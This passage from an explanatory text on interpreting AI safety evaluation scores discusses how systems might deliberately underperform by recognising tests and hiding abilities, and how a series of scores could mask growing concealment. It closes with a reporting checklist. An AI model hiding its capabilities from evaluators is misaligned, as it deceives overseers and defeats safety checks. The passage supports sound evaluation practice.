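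Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to average away because a system may apply one strategy to the whole test. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20% chance of recognising an evaluation and hiding its ability throughout. It will pass at least 20% of the time, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Even if a safe system always passes, a clean result reduces the odds of danger by at most a factor of five. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues more generally that a single strategy limits the total information from any number of tests. It also shows that a clean result is informative only if the method would have produced different results for safe and dangerous systems. A method with a 90% chance of eliciting harmful output from either kind cannot distinguish them.

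These biases can also change over time. Bova and colleagues warn that a series of scores could make systems look increasingly safe when they are only getting better at concealing their abilities. An unexpectedly low score from a more capable system may be an early sign of this, but smoothing would make that score stand out less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. This applies even when the estimate is low and its error band is narrow.

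### What a report should state

A reader who wants to judge a smoothed estimate or reproduce it needs:

- the unsmoothed scores and their dates, with the numbers of tasks, runs and sessions
- the versions of the system, tests, prompts, agent software and scoring rule, and any changes between dates
- the growth and measurement models, with the values of μ, q, r and φ and the source of each
- whether each estimate is filtered, smoothed or a forecast, and the date of the last score it uses
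- which errors the intervals include and which they leave out
- the results of the checks, including failures, and the number of scores behind them
- the estimates under other plausible settings
- the threshold, the date on which the evaluator set it, and the probabilities of being above it now and at the next evaluation
- the assumed costs of a false alarm and a missed crossing, and the rule for retesting
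- the effort spent on elicitation, and any evidence of contamination or underperformance
- revisions to earlier estimates, separating new evidence from changes in the method
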